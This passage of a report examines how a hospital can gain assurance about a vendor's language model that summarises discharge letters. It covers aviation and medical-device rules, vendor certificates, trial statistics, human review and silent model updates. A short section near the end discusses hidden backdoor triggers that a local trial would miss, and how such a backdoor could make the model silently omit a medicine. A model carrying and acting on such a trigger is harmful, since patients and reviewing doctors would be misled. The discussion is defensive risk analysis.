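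EASA treats development history as essential. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. But the detailed rules are still proposals. EASA published the first in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to each branch of aviation, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA closed consultation on a further draft of its technical guidance on 12 August 2026. The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) listed for publication at the end of the year.

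Language models fit this scheme badly. The developer of a general-purpose model never wrote a requirement about discharge letters, and the web pages and books used to train it do not represent such letters. According to mefby, the new draft still cautiously allows off-the-shelf language models, but it strictly limits how critical their task may be and requires careful evaluation of their performance. The buyer of such a model therefore compensates for having less evidence about its development by giving it a less critical task.

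EASA also says a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For the hospital, that would mean a doctor reading every old letter to check the summary, so the summary would save no time.

A good development record might also prove less for a trained model than for conventional software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that good practice in conventional software finds and removes faults at each stage. With a trained model, engineers can't trace a design decision through to the behaviour it causes, so following a standard rules out fewer faults. Adelard is equally cautious about testing, because a model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. A model that summarises two letters correctly could still get a similar third one wrong.

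### Software of unknown provenance in medicine

Medical software makers have long used components whose history they do not know. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, calls them "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A bought language model fits the first description and, from the vendor's side, usually the second.

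The standard requires the vendor to identify the component by name, maker and exact version, but not to reconstruct that history. If a failure could injure someone, the vendor must also state what the component has to do and what hardware and software it needs. The vendor must check the maker's published list of known faults for any that could lead to harm, and plan for updates.

Two of these duties are hard for a vendor to meet when it uses a language model through an online interface. The developer may change the model without changing the name the vendor uses for it, so the vendor may not know the exact version. The vendor would also need an itemised list of faults, with entries such as "sometimes omits a medicine that appears only in a table", but system cards describe weaknesses in general terms.

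*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) compares its approach to AI with the methods engineers developed for components whose workings are unknown. Its authors, Bloomfield and Rushby, assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler parts that can catch the failure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering rules that would also focus on the finished product. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In the paper, it asks how to handle third-party foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products), according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). Under one option, which resembles the licensing of doctors, makers would test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. RAPS's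 *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA would evaluate the final device as patients or doctors use it, not the foundation model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

The FDA has cleared at least one software device that uses language models to communicate with patients. UpDoc, which helps adults manage their insulin, was cleared in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first such device to be cleared. Its treatment plans follow protocols that clinicians define, as Hooper Lundy explains. These protocols limit the harm a mistaken model can do, even if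 nobody outside its developer knows how it was trained.

The hospital's product might not need clearance at all. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctors can review the basis for its output. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation. According to the National Law Review, the agency would not enforce device rules against certain software that recommends a specific antibiotic. A summary that a doctor can compare with the original letter seems less risky than such a recommendation. If the product is exempt, no regulator will have examined it before the hospital does.

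### What a vendor's certificates cover

The vendor will probably offer certificates and audit reports. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI. The auditor examines policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and controls, including procedures for recording where data came from. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. An auditor might look at one training run as an example, but the certificate doesn't confirm any particular statement about that run.

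A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm. It always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data as intended. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over several months. Either type may exclude controls at the vendor's suppliers, so a vendor could have an excellent report that doesn't cover the developer of its model.

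AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wants to make them insurable. Assessors check the assessed company's controls and test the agent every quarter. The tests could reveal that the summariser invents medicines or leaks patient data, which is more relevant to the hospital than most security controls. However, they do not cover the developer's training run.

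The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) come closest to covering how models are trained. Under these guidelines, the assessor obtains a complete list of the models that the provider developed or changed during the audit period, compares it with training job logs, and looks for evidence of adversarial tests, privacy evaluations and bias assessments in a sample of the models. Other steps cover licences for training data and signatures on weights and checkpoints. The assessor also checks whether existing SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits included the training environments, which a buyer should not assume.

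| Document | What the assessor examines | Is a particular training run in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages AI | Possibly as an example, but the certificate does not vouch for it |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and other chosen subjects | Usually not, and only the controls around it if the scope includes training systems |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The company's controls and the finished agent's behaviour | No |
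| Audit under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Policies, model inventory, training job logs, tests and signatures for sampled models | Partly, if the sample includes that model |

An assessor who followed the guidelines could discover a model that the provider had left off its list. But the parts on auditing and application security do not cover what each grader received during reinforcement learning, so the assessor could still miss an error like the exposed reasoning at Anthropic. The guidelines also apply to the developer, whereas the hospital is dealing with the vendor. The hospital should check whose name is on each document and whether the scope includes the model it is buying.

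### Making up for unknown training

The hospital might reasonably do without training records and rely on its own precautions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) support a similar approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to aim for the safe use of AI instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Engineers would treat the model as an untrusted black box and design the system around it to catch its mistakes.

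Summarising letters suits this approach. Because the task is specific, the hospital can list the ways it could go wrong, such as a missing allergy, a wrong dose or another patient's diagnosis. The model works from text it is given, so it is less likely to invent facts from its training data, though it can still misread the letter. An ordinary program could compare every medicine and dose in the summary with those in the letter. It would catch an invented drug but might miss that "stopped" had become "started". The vendor can also deny the model access to the internet and to the rest of the patient's record.

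Bloomfield and Rushby warn that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests of a system in use. The hospital would therefore next need a local trial, in which doctors compare summaries with the full letters, drawn at random from those it will really process. If they checked 1,000 letters and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be 0.3%, by the rule of thumb for tests that find no errors. If the hospital processes 20,000 letters a year, that would be 60 serious errors.

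Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about prediction. With no other information about a system, *n* hours without failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. The same holds for letters. If every error rate *p* from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the trial, the chance of *n* more good summaries after *n* good ones is

∫(1 − *p*)^(2*n*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1),

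which is almost exactly one half for *n* = 1,000. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system contained no faults, the same trial would make about 10,000 further successes likely. In conventional engineering, that prior confidence comes from examining the design and how the makers built it.

A trial can't give the hospital such confidence in a language model, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect to have huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. An audit of training can't either, because even the developer can't work out from the training records how the model will treat every letter. An audit could rule out particular faults, such as an undeclared dataset, but the hospital would still have to measure the model's accuracy itself.

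### Human review and monitoring

Human review could catch many of the remaining errors if the reviewers look for them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe automation bias, in which people come to trust a machine completely. Suppose 2% of the 20,000 summaries produced each year, or 400, contain a serious error. Doctors who compare each summary with the letter might catch 95% of these and miss 20. Doctors who only ask whether the summary sounds plausible might catch a quarter and miss 300. The hospital can measure what share of errors its doctors catch by planting errors in some practice summaries.

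Adelard adds that a supervisor helps only if they can tell when to intervene. Omissions are particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. The product could show the relevant passage of the letter beside each medicine and list the passages it left out. Giving doctors time for the check would also be fairer than making them responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

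Monitoring has the same difficulty, because complaints reveal few omissions and somebody has to keep rereading a random sample. If 1% of summaries are wrong, a weekly sample of 50 would include at least one bad summary in about 40% of weeks, which is enough to reveal a high error rate within a few months. The hospital could start with one ward and extend the product to others as evidence accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar method for aircraft, but it relies on prior confidence in the design and on future conditions resembling past ones.

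### Rare failures, silent updates and hidden triggers

Local precautions work less well when errors are concentrated in a small group of patients. Suppose one letter in 500 concerns a transplant patient, and the model gets a tenth of those letters wrong. A random trial of 1,000 letters would have only an 18% chance of including such an error, while a trial of 100 transplant letters would almost certainly include one. The hospital's doctors may suggest which groups to test, but they could use a developer's records to identify others for which there was little medical training data.

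An unannounced update can make an otherwise good trial irrelevant. Adelard notes that changing a model to correct one error can affect its behaviour on every input, so the hospital can't test only what the developer meant to change. In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a consultant recalls asking the FDA whether nightly benchmarks would catch a cloud vendor changing its model without notice. They might catch a large change, but the hospital would need to score about 800 letters each time to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

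People also carry habits over from an older version. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth, which killed 47 people. The left engine failed and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because it supplied the cabin air in the earlier 737s they knew. A doctor who has learned that a summariser always puts allergies in the first line could make a similar mistake after an update moves them.

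The best remedy is a contract in which the vendor promises a fixed version, notice of any change, and time to repeat the trial before the hospital switches. This works only if the developer offers the vendor the same terms. A signed hash of the weights would help to identify a model the hospital runs on its own computers, but for a remote model the hospital would also need proof that the hashed file produced the answers.

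Hidden triggers are harder to deal with, since a trial will almost certainly not include the phrase that activates them. Restricting the model's permissions limits what a backdoor could do, but the model could still leave a medicine out of a summary. A doctor who compares the medicines in the summary with those in the letter would catch the omission, whatever the cause. The risk grows when nobody compares them, or when the output starts an action.

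| Use of the model | Can local precautions make up for unknown training? |
|---|---|
| The summary appears beside the letter, and a doctor checks medicines and allergies | Largely, after a proper trial and with a fixed version |
| The summary replaces the letter in a busy emergency department | Only if a much larger trial, including rare groups of patients, supports it |
| The summary goes straight to the patient | Not on a trial alone, because the patient may be unable to recognise an error |
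| The output orders medicines or cancels appointments automatically | No, unless independent rules block every seriously harmful action |

None of these precautions helps with the fourth claim, that the developer obtained its data lawfully. The hospital can ask the vendor for a warranty and for compensation if somebody sues. That protects the hospital's budget only up to the amount the vendor can pay, which may not be much if the vendor is a small company. But the vendor would be making a promise about data it has never seen. Assurance would require someone independent to compare the developer's licences with the data used in the training run.
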